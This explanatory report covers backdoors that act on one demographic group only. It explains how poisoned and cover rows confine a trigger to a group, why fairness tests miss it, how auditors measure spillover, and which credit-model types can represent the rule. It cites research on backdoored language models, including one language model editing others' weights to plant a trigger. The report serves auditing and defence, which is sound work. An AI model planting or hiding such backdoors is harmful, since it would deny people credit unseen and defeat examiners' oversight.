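# Backdoors that act on one demographic group only: how they work, how spillover is measured, and how to audit credit models for them

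## What a group-conditioned backdoor is and who could plant one

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that changes the model's output when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. A group-conditioned backdoor acts only when the trigger appears on a member of one particular group. Consider a lender that uses a trained model to approve or deny loan applications. In testing, the model has similar approval rates and makes similar errors for younger and older applicants. But when an applicant is under 25 and one column of the application holds an unusual value, say a loan-purpose code that almost no genuine application contains, the model denies the loan however good the rest of the application is. A 40-year-old applicant with the same code gets the same decision she would have got without it.

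NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first backdoor in a trained model to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and changed their labels, so that the classifier learned to associate the patch with the new label. Backdoors that single out a group of people came later. Xue, Lou and Zheng built one for text classifiers in *BadFair* (2024), and Luo and Shu built one in *Anchoring Bias* (2026) for models that take images and text together.

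### Model, trigger and group

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. The lender's classifier takes one row of a table, with columns for income, age, existing debt and so on, and returns "approve" or "deny". (Many credit models return a score, which the lender turns into a decision with a cutoff, but the points here apply to both kinds.) A training algorithm produces the classifier's rules, rather than a person writing them by hand. It adjusts the model's internal numbers until the outputs match the training data, here past applications labeled with the right answers, as closely as possible. The algorithm can use any pattern that improves the match, including one that somebody put into the data on purpose.

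That is how most published backdoors get in. The attacker prepares poisoned rows: training rows altered to carry the trigger and the target label, which is the output the attacker wants to force. In a table, the trigger is a chosen value, or combination of values, in one or more columns. *CatBack* (2025), a study of backdoors in tabular data, gives the usual formal statement. Write *f* for the model, *x* for an input, *T*(*x*) for the same input with the trigger written into it, and *y\** for the target label. A successful backdoor then satisfies

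*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *y\** for every *x*.

In a group-conditioned backdoor, this equation holds only for members of the target group. For everyone else, *f*(*T*(*x*)) should equal the correct label for *x* despite the trigger. Luo and Shu write the attacker's aim as a sum of three training penalties: one for wrong answers on inputs without the trigger, one for wrong answers on triggered inputs from outside the target group, and one for any answer other than the target label on triggered inputs from inside it.

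Two more terms belong to the law and to statistics. A protected attribute is a characteristic such as sex, age or ethnicity on which the law restricts unequal treatment. A group fairness measure compares a model's decisions across the groups that such an attribute defines. Demographic parity holds when the model approves the same share of each group:

P(approve | under 25) = P(approve | 25 or over).

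Equal opportunity is the same comparison restricted to creditworthy applicants, meaning those who would repay. The two measures can disagree because groups may differ in how often they repay. Equal opportunity is also harder to estimate, because a lender sees repayment only on the loans it granted. In practice, examiners tolerate some gap on either measure and ask whether it is too large.

With these terms, the lender's model comes down to four cases.

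| | Trigger absent | Trigger present |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant under 25 (target group) | Ordinary decision on the merits | Denial, whatever the merits |
| Applicant 25 or over (non-target group) | Ordinary decision on the merits | Same decision as without the trigger |

The table shows what the attacker wants. Real models seldom match the lower right cell exactly, because the trigger also causes spillover, meaning that the model rejects some older applicants it would otherwise approve.

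Fairness tests miss the upper right cell because triggered rows are too rare to noticeably change the measured rates. Suppose the model approves a share *a* of applicants under 25, but rejects any who carry the trigger. If a share *q* of the group's test rows carry it and are otherwise typical, the measured approval rate is *a*(1 − *q*) instead of *a*. With one triggered row in ten thousand, the rate changes by at most a hundredth of a percentage point, which no examiner would remark on. The same arithmetic applies to equal opportunity and accuracy. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that checks a purchased loan classifier on held-out data, and explains that random spot-checks will not find wrong behaviour on inputs that are rare in the data. To fill in the right-hand column, an examiner has to add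 the trigger to test rows, but the examiner does not know what the trigger is.

### Neighbouring problems

Ordinary bias belongs in the left-hand column. A model that has learned from past lending to score young applicants too low does so with or without a trigger, and comparing approval rates reveals it. This bias can arise without anyone intending it. But honest training can also produce a rule that looks planted. Genuine loan data may contain a rare code that really did go with default among young borrowers, and a model trained on that data would behave much as a backdoored one does in the upper right cell. NIST reports a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some assumption about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features of the data. A model's behaviour alone may therefore show that a rule exists without showing that anyone planted it. Bi,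 Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) warn in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that defences against backdoors can mistake benign differences between subgroups for malicious ones.

An attacker can also exploit ordinary bias without planting anything. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) took a commercial-grade filter for sexual images and searched for alterations to face pictures that would make its output differ by demographic group. They only needed to submit pictures and read the results, without access to the filter's training data or its weights (the internal numbers set during training). They call the method a backdoor, but it isn't one as this report uses the term, because nobody has altered the model and an examiner looking for signs of tampering would find none.

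Poisoning can harm a group without a trigger. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack in which the adversary adds mislabelled rows resembling the people to be harmed. The model then makes errors on such people, and no one has to alter their applications. For the lender, this would mean denials in both cells of the upper row, which a fairness test could detect if the examiner tests the right subgroup. If the harmed group were young renters in one occupation, for example, a comparison by age alone could miss the harm because it would be averaged over all young applicants.

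An ordinary backdoor denies every applicant who carries the trigger, whatever their group. This is the kind the *CatBack* equation describes and most detection methods are designed to find. It does great harm to applicants who carry the trigger but barely affects fairness between groups, since young and old applicants with the trigger fare equally badly. Xue and colleagues started from the observation that the standard text backdoors they tried treated all groups alike and so were useless for discrimination.

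Reviews such as *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) distinguish class-specific backdoors, which act only on inputs of a certain true class, from class-agnostic ones, which ignore the true class. A class-specific backdoor at the lender might deny triggered applicants only if they would have repaid. Its condition is the outcome the model is meant to predict, whereas a group condition is some other fact about the person. The two overlap when group and outcome are correlated. If young applicants at this lender default more often than older ones, a backdoor limited to likely defaulters will affect a larger share of young applicants, and an examiner could easily mistake one kind of backdoor for the other. Comparing young and older applicants with the same true outcome can separate them.

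### Which groups, and how the model knows them

The targeted group need not be one that the law protects. It may be demographic (people under 25, women, one ethnicity) or economic (low earners, tenants, people with a single credit line). An examiner who tests only protected attributes will miss a rule aimed at low earners, even though that rule can heavily burden a protected group with lower incomes.

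The group also does not have to be a column in the table. The rule can use age directly if the table includes it, but if the lender has removed it, the model may still infer it in part from proxies, which are permitted columns that carry some of the same information, such as length of credit history and years in the current job. Xue and colleagues worked with sentences, which have no field for the group they concern. In one of their experiments the target group was comments on Jewish topics, so the model had to recognise the topic from the words. Jagielski and colleagues define a group either by matching annotated features or by clustering the inputs in a model's internal representation. Cerreta and Costa cite earlier work on what they call overlearning, in which a model trained for one task implicitly learns to recognise attributes that the task does not require.

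Deleting the age column from a credit model's data does not rule out a backdoor conditioned on age, because the model can infer age from the rest of an applicant's file. This inference is imprecise, so the backdoor will also affect a 30-year-old whose file resembles a 22-year-old's, and it will miss some 22-year-olds with long credit histories.

### Who could plant the rule

Gao and colleagues find that a backdoor can be introduced at every stage of building and running a model except testing. For a lender, it is more useful to consider what each party involved can access or change.

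A data supplier, such as a credit bureau, a broker that passes on past applications, or a partner whose loan book the lender has bought, can alter rows. In Xue and colleagues' scenario, a supplier who knows part of the dataset can plant a backdoor by tampering with a small share of it, with no knowledge of the model and no say in training. To confine the backdoor to one group, the supplier would generally also want cover rows, which are rows from outside the target group that carry the trigger but keep their correct label. If the label records whether the borrower repaid, and the lender takes it from its own payment system, an outside supplier can alter the other columns but not the label. NIST calls attacks under this restriction "clean-label" and notes that they typically need more poisoned samples. The seller of a loan book can alter the labels too, because the book includes the repayment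 records.

An outsourced trainer can alter the rows, the labels, the training program, its random starting values and the finished model. *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) treats outsourced trainers and compromised data sources as the two scenarios worth studying for tables. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain training methods a dishonest trainer can use the prescribed data and algorithm, tamper only with the random numbers, and deliver a backdoored model that no efficient test can distinguish from an honestly trained one, even with full access to its weights. Their backdoors work on any input, not just on one group, but the result still shows that clean training data are not enough reason for a lender to trust a trainer.

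A model vendor sells or gives away a ready-made model, which the lender uses as it is or trains further on its own data. The vendor has the same powers as the trainer until delivery, and none of them afterwards. Further training often removes simpler backdoors, but Luo and Shu designed theirs to survive it, assuming a vendor who never sees the customer's data but can guess what kind of data it will be. After two further rounds of training, accuracy on triggered skin-lesion images still differed by more than 27 percentage points between the groups. Luo and Shu used large models that combine images and text, so their result is weak evidence of how a backdoor would fare in a model trained on tabular credit data, but it is a reason not to rely on retraining to remove one.

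An insider can alter whatever their job gives them access to. A data engineer can edit the training table, a developer can change the code that prepares it, and an administrator can swap the model file. The lender's programs also use software libraries written by outsiders. Gao and colleagues observe that an attacker who poisons such code doesn't need to see the data or the model and could reach the largest number of victims. NIST points out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the inputs at decision time. Insiders differ from outside attackers because an employee who can influence the training table and edit live applications has both kinds of control without needing an accomplice.

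### Harm and favours

Somebody has to put the trigger on the application, and who will do so depends on the attacker's motive. If the aim is to harm the group, the target label is "deny" and the victim will not cooperate. The attacker then needs either access to incoming applications, through a broker's software, a web form or a back-office system, or a trigger that members of the group already carry. The second case is harder for an examiner to deal with, because the trigger is an ordinary fact about the applicant. *FIDA (2026)*, a study of backdoors in face recognition, raises the related concern that some people will accidentally set off triggers such as glasses or facial hair, but it did not measure how often this happens.

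Xue and colleagues suggest that an attacker might want to manipulate public opinion or simply create chaos. In lending, a competitor or a disgruntled employee might want the lender caught discriminating. The lender's own management, which controls both the training and the applications, might want to turn away a group it considers unprofitable while still passing a fairness examination. An examiner who assumes that the lender is always the victim will not look for this.

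If the aim is to grant favours, the target label is "approve" and the applicant is a willing customer. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine the outsourced trainer running an illicit "profile-cleaning" service, which tells clients how to change a few digits of their application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the bank is sure to approve it. With a group condition, this trigger would work only for applicants from one group, and members of that group who hadn't bought it would still be judged on their merits. The immediate loser is the lender, which takes on bad loans. The group's approval rate may even rise slightly, so a fairness test that checks only for harm would miss this backdoor too.

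### Cases on record

No one has publicly documented a backdoor in a lending model, whether aimed at one group or at everyone. NIST lists three real poisoning incidents: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users corrupted within a day in 2016, mass mailings meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and doctored malware samples sent to the scanning service VirusTotal. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. Outsiders have much less opportunity to poison a credit model that learns from a lender's own loan book, which is a reason to look first at suppliers and staff. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that lending models are free of backdoors, because ordinary testing does not reveal a working backdoor.

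Paying insiders for undeserved credit approval is well documented, though the people involved tampered with records rather than models. In *Two Men From North Carolina and Georgia Charged With Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania announced an indictment alleging that the defendants paid an insider at the credit bureau TransUnion to doctor their own and their clients' scores. The Los Angeles Times article *Fraud at Credit Bureaus Alleged* covered an earlier federal case about insiders who removed damaging entries from files at all three major US bureaus. One Experian employee, who received $300 to $500 a week for doing this, pleaded guilty.

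According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, such fraud came to light when investigators at TD Bank noticed an unusual number of fraudulent auto loans from one dealership and found that the borrowers' TransUnion reports often showed far higher scores than earlier reports on the same people. TransUnion then traced the changes to a single employee, who had not documented any reason for them. A backdoor would deprive investigators of that comparison, because the credit file could be accurate in every entry that matters and the only anomaly could be an odd value in a column that nobody had reason to check.

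## Measuring the effect inside and outside the group

Suppose an examiner suspects that the loan-purpose code from the lender's example triggers the backdoor, and has 10,000 past applications to test it on. The examiner runs each application through the model twice, once as submitted and once with only the loan-purpose code changed to the suspected trigger.

| | Under 25 (target group) | 25 or over (non-target group) |
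|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Denials without the trigger | 600 (30%) | 2,000 (25%) |
| Denials with the trigger | 1,800 (90%) | 2,960 (37%) |
| Extra denials | 1,200 (60 points) | 960 (12 points) |

For a group *g*, write *S*(*g*) for the attack success rate, the share of triggered applicants who receive the target label, and *B*(*g*) for the base rate, the share who receive that label without the trigger. The effect of the trigger on the group is

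*E*(*g*) = *S*(*g*) − *B*(*g*).

The effect is 60 points inside the target group and 12 points outside it. Those 12 points are the spillover, a fifth of the effect inside the group. The difference between the two effects, 48 points, measures how selective the backdoor is.

A selective backdoor can still harm many people outside its target group. If every applicant carried the trigger, the lender would turn away 1,200 more young applicants and 960 more older ones. The trigger affects each older applicant a fifth as much, but there are four times as many of them, so the total harm outside the group is four-fifths of the harm inside it. With 10,000 older applicants, the two totals would be equal. These are potential denials. An attacker who types the trigger code only into young people's applications would cause none of the 960 among older applicants.

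### Why the raw success rate misleads

Xue and colleagues report the attack success rate separately for the target and non-target groups. Their formula counts every triggered input that receives the target label, including those that would have received it anyway. At the lender, this gives 90% inside the group and 37% outside, but 25 of the 37 points are ordinary denials. Comparing the two rates therefore overstates the spillover, because it makes the backdoor look two-fifths as strong outside the group as inside. A model with no backdoor would score 30% and 25% on the same measure.

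The raw rate comes from work on image classifiers, where it is less misleading. Such classifiers usually choose among many labels, so few inputs get the target label by chance. In research on class-specific backdoors, the source class is the class on which the trigger is meant to work. *CASSOCK* (2022) defines the false-positive rate as the probability that a triggered input from any other class receives the target label. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, trained a model to recognise 200 celebrities and planted a backdoor that worked only on faces with glasses. The model gave the attacker's chosen name to 5.6% of faces with the trigger but no glasses. Without a backdoor, the figure would probably be well under 1%, so nearly all of the 5.6% is spillover.

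With ten labels, the base rate is larger but still modest. *T-Backdoor* (2026) reports "false trigger rates" of 27% to 41% for backdoors that succeeded on about 80% of source-class inputs. The models classified about 67% of clean inputs correctly. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, about 4% of other inputs would receive the target label without a trigger, and most of the reported rate would be spillover. The lender's credit model has only two labels and denies a quarter of older applicants without a trigger, so the figure to compare with these published rates is closer to 12% than to 37%.

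### Subtracting the base rate or counting only approved applicants

The simplest correction is subtraction. For models that label the relation between two objects in a picture, *Understanding Backdoor Attacks in Scene Graph Generation via Global Context Pathway* (2026) takes the attack success rate and subtracts the rate at which the targeted pairs wrongly receive the target label on clean pictures. The lender's 60 and 12 points come from the same kind of subtraction.

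The alternative is to count only applicants whom the model approved before the trigger was added, since only they can lose an approval. Of every 100 older applicants, 75 had been approved. If no denial turns into an approval, 12 of those 75 lose theirs, or 16%. Among young applicants, the figure is 60 of 70, or 86%.

The condition about denials matters because the two denial rates show only the net change. Suppose the trigger also turned 200 of the older applicants' denials into approvals. For the denial rate to still end at 37%, the trigger must have turned 1,160 approvals into denials, which is 19% of the 6,000. In the extreme case, all 2,000 denials become approvals and 2,960 approvals, or 49%, become denials. An examiner who has kept both decisions for each applicant can count the changes in each direction.

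Subtracting the base denial rate from the rate with the trigger gives the extra denials per hundred applicants, and multiplying that by the size of the group gives the net number of people harmed. But subtraction makes groups with high base rates look less affected, because their denial rates have less room to rise. Suppose the trigger adds 12 points in two groups, one with a base denial rate of 25% and the other with 70%. Dividing the increase by the base approval rate shows that people who would have been approved have a 16% chance of losing the loan in the first group and a 40% chance in the second. Division is better for comparing groups with different base rates, and the examiner can easily report both results.

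A third approach leaves out inputs whose true label is already the target label. *FIDA* does this in some of its tests and calls the result strict attack success rate. The lender would have to count only applicants who would repay, but it does not know which of the people it refused would have done so. This approach also leaves part of the base rate in place, because a model denies some creditworthy applicants without any trigger. *FIDA*'s results by race have the same problem. For faces labelled "Others", the backdoored model was right on only 27% of pictures without the trigger. Some of the remaining 73% may already have received the target label, "White", so a strict success rate above 99% in that group probably overstates the trigger's effect.

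### Accuracy gaps between groups

Both Xue and colleagues and Luo and Shu also report the gap in accuracy between the groups. With *A* for accuracy, the gap is

|*A*(target) − *A*(non-target)|,

calculated once on clean inputs and once on triggered ones. A group-conditioned backdoor should show a small gap on clean inputs and a large one on triggered inputs.

The gap can hide spillover completely. In Luo and Shu's test on pictures of skin lesions, before any further training, the target group was women.

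| | Women (target group) | Men (non-target group) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean pictures | 83.9% | 75.6% |
| Accuracy on triggered pictures | 11.3% | 60.5% |
| Loss caused by the trigger | 72.6 points | 15.1 points |

Luo and Shu report the gap on triggered pictures, 49.2 points. The losses in the bottom row, calculated by subtraction, show that the trigger lowered accuracy for men by 15 points, about a fifth of the drop for women. A backdoor that left men at 75.6% and lowered women to 26.4% would produce the same gap with no spillover. Because the gap is an absolute value, it also doesn't show which group had the higher accuracy. The model was more accurate for women than for men on clean pictures and far less accurate for women on triggered ones, so the trigger changed the difference between the groups by 57.5 points, not 49.2.

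Accuracy has another drawback for a lender. When the trigger forces a denial on someone who would have defaulted, the denial counts as correct. A backdoor that denies applicants whether or not they would repay therefore lowers accuracy by less than the number of changed decisions suggests. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a small effect of this kind in language models that classify reviews as positive or negative. On clean reviews, tampering with one model raised the error rate on positive reviews by 0.73 points and lowered it on negative reviews by 0.55. Overall accuracy changed by only 0.09 points, although an average of 46.5 predictions changed in each test. Counting denials avoids this problem and does not require repayment records.

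### Collateral damage and other names

Jagielski and colleagues divide the harm from a poisoning attack into target damage, the loss of accuracy on the inputs under attack, and collateral damage, the loss of accuracy on inputs the attacker wants to leave alone. For an ordinary backdoor, they count all triggered inputs as targets and all natural inputs as ones to leave alone. Refusing a loan to a 40-year-old with the trigger would therefore count as target damage. If the backdoor is conditioned on a group she doesn't belong to, the refusal should count as collateral damage instead. Collateral damage then includes both spillover and any harm the backdoor does to applicants without the trigger.

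Liu and colleagues use the word "spillover" itself, but for a different quantity. They had one language model edit the weights of smaller ones so that a section sign (§) right after the prompt turned positive reviews negative. They then tested near misses, such as a doubled sign or a sign followed by a full stop. For each near miss *c*, spillover is the change in the error rate on positive reviews:

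spillover(*c*) = error(edited model, *c*) − error(original model, *c*).

This measures how far the effect spreads to similar triggers, whereas this report uses the word for its spread to other people. Liu and colleagues' baseline is still useful, because comparing the altered model with the untouched one on the same input removes any reaction to the pattern that a clean model would also have. Their untouched models already labelled 0.7% to 5.1% of positive reviews negative when the exact trigger was present. At the lender, a model without a backdoor might deny a few more applicants who carry the rare code because the code really is associated with default, and the 12 points would include those denials. An examiner who can train a comparison model on trusted data can measure its reaction to the code and subtract that too.

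"False-positive rate" is the most confusing name. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) uses it for look-alike triggers and calls the *CASSOCK* measure the "suspicion rate". Ma and colleagues have two false-positive rates, one for inputs that have the trigger but not the group's feature and one for inputs that have the feature but not the trigger. Studies of detectors use the term for the share of clean models or inputs that a detector wrongly flags. Before comparing published figures, an examiner has to check which inputs each one was calculated from.

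| Input tested | At the lender | Names in use |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger on someone outside the group | A 40-year-old with the code | False-positive rate (*CASSOCK*, Ma and colleagues); false trigger rate (*T-Backdoor*); suspicion rate (*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*) |
| No trigger on a member of the group | A 22-year-old with an ordinary code | False-positive rate (Ma and colleagues) |
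| Look-alike trigger on a member of the group | A 22-year-old with a similar code | False-positive rate (*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation*); spillover (Liu and colleagues) |

### Splitting "everyone else"

The lender's 12 points are an average over 8,000 people, and the trigger may affect some more than others. Suppose 1,000 of them are aged 25 to 29 and 7,000 are 30 or over, with a base rate of 25% in both age bands. The following figures are consistent with the lender's totals.

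| | 25 to 29 | 30 or over | All 25 or over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 7,000 | 8,000 |
| Denial rate without the trigger | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Denial rate with the trigger | 79% | 31% | 37% |
| Extra denials | 540 | 420 | 960 |

The trigger adds 54 points for people in their late twenties, almost as much as for the target group, but only 6 points for those over 30. Averaging these two groups would hide the large effect on the younger one and make the backdoor look fairly selective, with mild spillover.

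In image classifiers, spillover can differ between classes. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) tested models whose backdoor had a single source class by putting the trigger on 1,000 test images from each of eight other classes. In many of the models, a high share of the images from some classes received the target label. The study calls this share the class collateral damage rate and attributes the high rates to a resemblance between those classes and the source class. A single average, like the 12.1% of triggered images from other classes that a model misclassified in *Demon in the Variant* (2019), could hide such differences.

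The 2019 detection study also found it hard to distinguish a backdoor with one source class and heavy collateral damage from one with several source classes. The examiner has the same difficulty with the lender's 79%. The attacker may have targeted people under 25 and also affected those aged 25 to 29, or may have targeted everyone under 30. The examiner can't tell which from the rates, but the effect on the people refused a loan is the same.

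The examiner should choose subgroups based on how the model might identify the target group. If it uses age, the neighbouring groups are the adjoining age bands. If it relies on proxies, they are people of any age with short credit histories or little time in their current job, and the examiner should split the non-target group by those columns as well. Errors in the recorded ages will blur the comparison whichever subgroups the examiner chooses. The test applications should also cover the lender's full range of customers. When Liu and colleagues developed their edits on Yelp reviews, the worst error increase on near-miss triggers averaged 3.6 points on other Yelp reviews but 9.9 points on film reviews, which are longer and more varied.

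### Confidence intervals for small cells

Splitting the group leaves fewer people in each cell, and the rates become less certain. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The examiner's data are paired, because each applicant appears with and without the trigger. Let *a* be the number of approvals that become denials, *b* the number of denials that become approvals, and *n* the size of the group. Then

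*E* = (*a* − *b*) / *n*

standard error of *E* = √(*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)² / *n*) / *n*

and the interval is *E* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If no denials become approvals, the lender's effects are 60 ± 2.1 points inside the group and 12 ± 0.7 points outside it. For the difference between them, the examiner squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 48 ± 2.3 points. With thousands of applicants, chance is not a serious worry.

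It becomes one in small cells. Say the examiner looks at 25 previously approved applicants aged 25 to 29 who have a single credit line, and the trigger costs 3 of them their approval. The rate is 12%, and the textbook interval for a proportion, *p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), runs from −1% to 25%. A negative share is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

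The range is 4% to 30%, so the result is compatible with either slight or heavy spillover. The examiner needs a larger sample of people before deciding which.

If none of the *n* approved applicants in a cell loses the loan when the trigger is added, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 40 applicants, that is 7.5%. To rule out a rate above 1%, the examiner needs about 300 approved applicants with no changed decisions. Because the examiner adds the trigger, the sample size is limited only by the number of people in the subgroup, not by how rare the trigger is in real applications. The examiner can also include applications from earlier years.

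Checking many subgroups makes at least one misleading result more likely. On average, one in twenty 95% intervals will miss the true value. A standard remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance by the number of subgroups. With twenty subgroups, each interval becomes a 99.75% interval, and *z* rises from 1.96 to about 3.02.

Liu and colleagues required their edited models to pass a check on 256 reviews, half of them positive, in which near-miss triggers could raise the error rate by at most 10 points. One model passed but then showed an increase of 11 points on a much larger set. This is not surprising, because with 128 reviews of each kind, a rate near 10% is uncertain by about 5 points either way. Results also varied between edits. Three separate edits of the same model, developed on the same reviews, produced worst-case increases of 0.6, 1.3 and 11 points. An interval calculated from applicants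 therefore describes only the model tested, and the examiner should measure the spillover again if the lender retrains it, even on the same data.

### When the trigger occurs naturally

So far the examiner has put the trigger on everyone. If the trigger is a value that real applicants sometimes have, it will also act by accident, and it may do so more often in one group than in another. For a group of *n* applicants, of whom a share *q* carry the trigger naturally, the expected number of extra denials is

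*n* × *q* × *E*,

provided that the people who carry it are otherwise typical of their group.

If the lender's trigger were a more common value, found in 1% of young applicants' files and 3% of older applicants' files, the model would wrongly deny 2,000 × 0.01 × 0.60 = 12 young applicants and 8,000 × 0.03 × 0.12 ≈ 29 older ones. Most of the people accidentally denied would be outside the target group, but the risk per person would still be higher for young applicants, at 0.6% compared with 0.36% for older ones.

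*FIDA* measures one of the two factors for faces, how often the trigger works on each group. Its backdoor is not group-conditioned, and its default trigger is a pair of thickened eyebrows. The strict success rate ranged from 99.08% to 99.74% across four of the five race labels in the test data. The fifth label, "White", had no rate because it was the target. The spread of 0.66 points is too small to mean much, since it would amount to about two pictures in the smallest group, which had 351 clean test pictures. If the trigger works almost equally well on everyone, any inequality in accidental activation must come from how often people naturally have the feature. *FIDA* predicts that this will vary with age, gender expression and cultural practices, among other things, but the size of the inequality remains unknown.

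Objects that resemble the trigger can also set off a backdoor by accident. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), more than half of 26 everyday accessories set off a bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, with headbands and hats among the most likely to do so. The accessories set off sunglasses backdoors only 20% of the time on average. The paper traces this lower rate to three people in the clean training data who wore ordinary glasses. When the model was retrained without them, all 15 test pairs of sunglasses set off the backdoor every time. The paper does not break its results down by demographic group, but members of groups that wear hats, headscarves or glasses more often would presumably be more likely to set off such backdoors by accident.

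An examiner can count a lender's accidental denials directly by reversing the test. The examiner replaces the suspect value with an ordinary one in the genuine applications that contain it, then records how many denials become approvals in each age group. Because this test uses the applicants who actually have the value, it does not assume that they are typical. It can still overstate the harm if the value actually predicts risk, because an untampered model would also approve some of those applicants once the value was replaced.

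## Why a trigger spreads to other groups, and which models can confine it

The lender's trigger raises the denial rate by 60 points among young applicants and by 12 points among older ones. To bring the second figure down to zero, the model would need a rule that combines the loan-purpose code with the applicant's age. In such a rule, called an interaction, the effect of one column depends on the value of another. *Boosting insights in insurance tariff plans with tree-based machine learning methods* (2019) explains that when columns interact, a model's predictions are no longer the sum of each column's separate effect. Some models can only add up separate effects, and training usually won't produce an interaction in the others unless the data require it.

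### Why training favours the broader rule

Suppose an attacker adds the code to 200 training rows of young applicants and labels them "deny". The rules "deny anyone with the code" and "deny anyone under 25 with the code" then fit those rows equally well. They differ only for older applicants with the code, and the training table contains almost none. The usual training objective does not favour the narrower rule either. As Luo and Shu write it, the objective for a standard backdoor rewards correct answers on clean inputs and the target label on triggered ones, whatever the group.

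Xue and colleagues compared the two ways of poisoning a language model that classified comments as toxic or harmless. When they poisoned comments about every group, the trigger produced the target label on 98.1% of comments about the target group and 97.9% of the others. When they poisoned only comments about the target group, the figures were 97.6% and 97.4%, so restricting the poisoned rows to one group made almost no difference to where the backdoor worked. These are raw rates, but accuracy on triggered comments also differed by only 1.5 points between the groups. The rate outside the target group fell to 24.4% when the training data included cover rows, which contradict the broader rule.

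Research on image classifiers supports this indirectly. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (2023) compared triggers that vary from picture to picture with fixed ones, and found the fixed ones easier for a neural network to learn. A varying pattern differs from a condition on a group, but both require the network to use more than one simple cue to recognise when to act.

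### The additive scorecard

A logistic scorecard, a traditional type of credit model, can only add. Each column contributes a number of points, and the total determines the odds of denial, *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability:

log(odds of denial) = *a* + *b* × young + *c* × trigger + points for the other columns.

Here "young" and "trigger" are 1 if true and 0 if not. Adding *c* to the log-odds of denial multiplies the odds by e^*c*, the same factor for everyone. To raise the denial rate of young applicants from 30% to 90%, the trigger has to multiply their odds of denial by 21.

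| | Under 25 | 25 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Denial rate without the trigger | 30% | 25% |
| Odds without the trigger | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Odds multiplied by 21 | 9 | 7 |
| Denial rate with the trigger | 90% | 87.5% |

The spillover is 62.5 points, slightly more than the effect inside the target group, because older applicants had more approvals to lose.

Holding the older group at 37% requires another term, *d* × young × trigger, which is zero unless the applicant is young and the trigger is present. Going from 25% to 37% multiplies the odds by 1.76, so *c* is 0.57. The total for young applicants must still be log 21, or 3.04, which leaves about 2.5 for *d*. The trigger therefore has to multiply a young applicant's odds by 21, about twelve times the factor for an older applicant. A developer can add such a term to a scorecard by creating a column for it, but anyone who reads the list of columns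 would see it.

This calculation treats all members of a group as equally likely to be denied. In practice their scores vary, and the trigger turns an approval into a denial only if the score was close enough to the cutoff. An additive scorecard could therefore produce the lender's 60 and 12 points if 86% of approved young applicants, but only 16% of approved older ones, were that close. This is unlikely for two groups with such similar denial rates. But if one group's scores do cluster just on the approved side of the cutoff, a trigger that ignores group membership will look selective. The examiner can check for this by comparing young and older applicants who had the same score before the trigger was added. If the model is additive, the trigger will change their scores by the same amount.

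### Trees and neural networks

A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, called splits. Two splits can confine the lender's backdoor to applicants under 25. The first separates those applicants from older ones, and the second checks the younger group's applications for the trigger code. If the code is present, the tree denies the loan. Otherwise, it continues with ordinary questions about income and debt. Older applicants go straight from the first split to those ordinary questions, so their applications are never checked for the code.

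The same poisoned rows can produce complete spillover or none, depending on whether the tree splits first on the code or on age. If it splits on the code first, and every training row with the code is a young applicant labelled "deny", a further split by age would gain nothing, so the tree denies everyone with the code. Adding a few older applicants with the code and correct labels would make the age split worthwhile. But if there are too few of them to support further splits, the tree may give all older applicants with the code the majority label, "approve", including those it would otherwise have refused.

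Boosted trees, a common choice for tabular data, add up the outputs of many small trees. *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* (2021) explains that trees with a single split produce an additive model, while deeper trees allow interactions among as many columns as the tree has levels. A boosted model made of single-split trees therefore has the same limitation as the scorecard, but trees with two levels can combine age with the code. Each tree usually makes only a small correction, so the rule may be spread across dozens of trees.

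Developers can also restrict interactions directly. *Functional Decomposition and Estimation of Irreversibility in Time Series via Machine Learning* (2024) describes a setting in XGBoost, a boosting library, that controls which columns may appear in the same branch. A lender could use it to keep age and loan purpose out of the same branch. Loan purpose could still share a branch with a proxy for age, such as length of credit history, and the setting would not prevent a backdoor that acts on everyone.

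A neural network can represent the rule with a single hidden unit that computes

max(0, young + trigger − 1).

The result is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. If the network adds 3 times this value to the log-odds of denial, the trigger affects only young applicants. Trained networks usually spread this computation across several units, but the example shows that even a small network can represent the rule.

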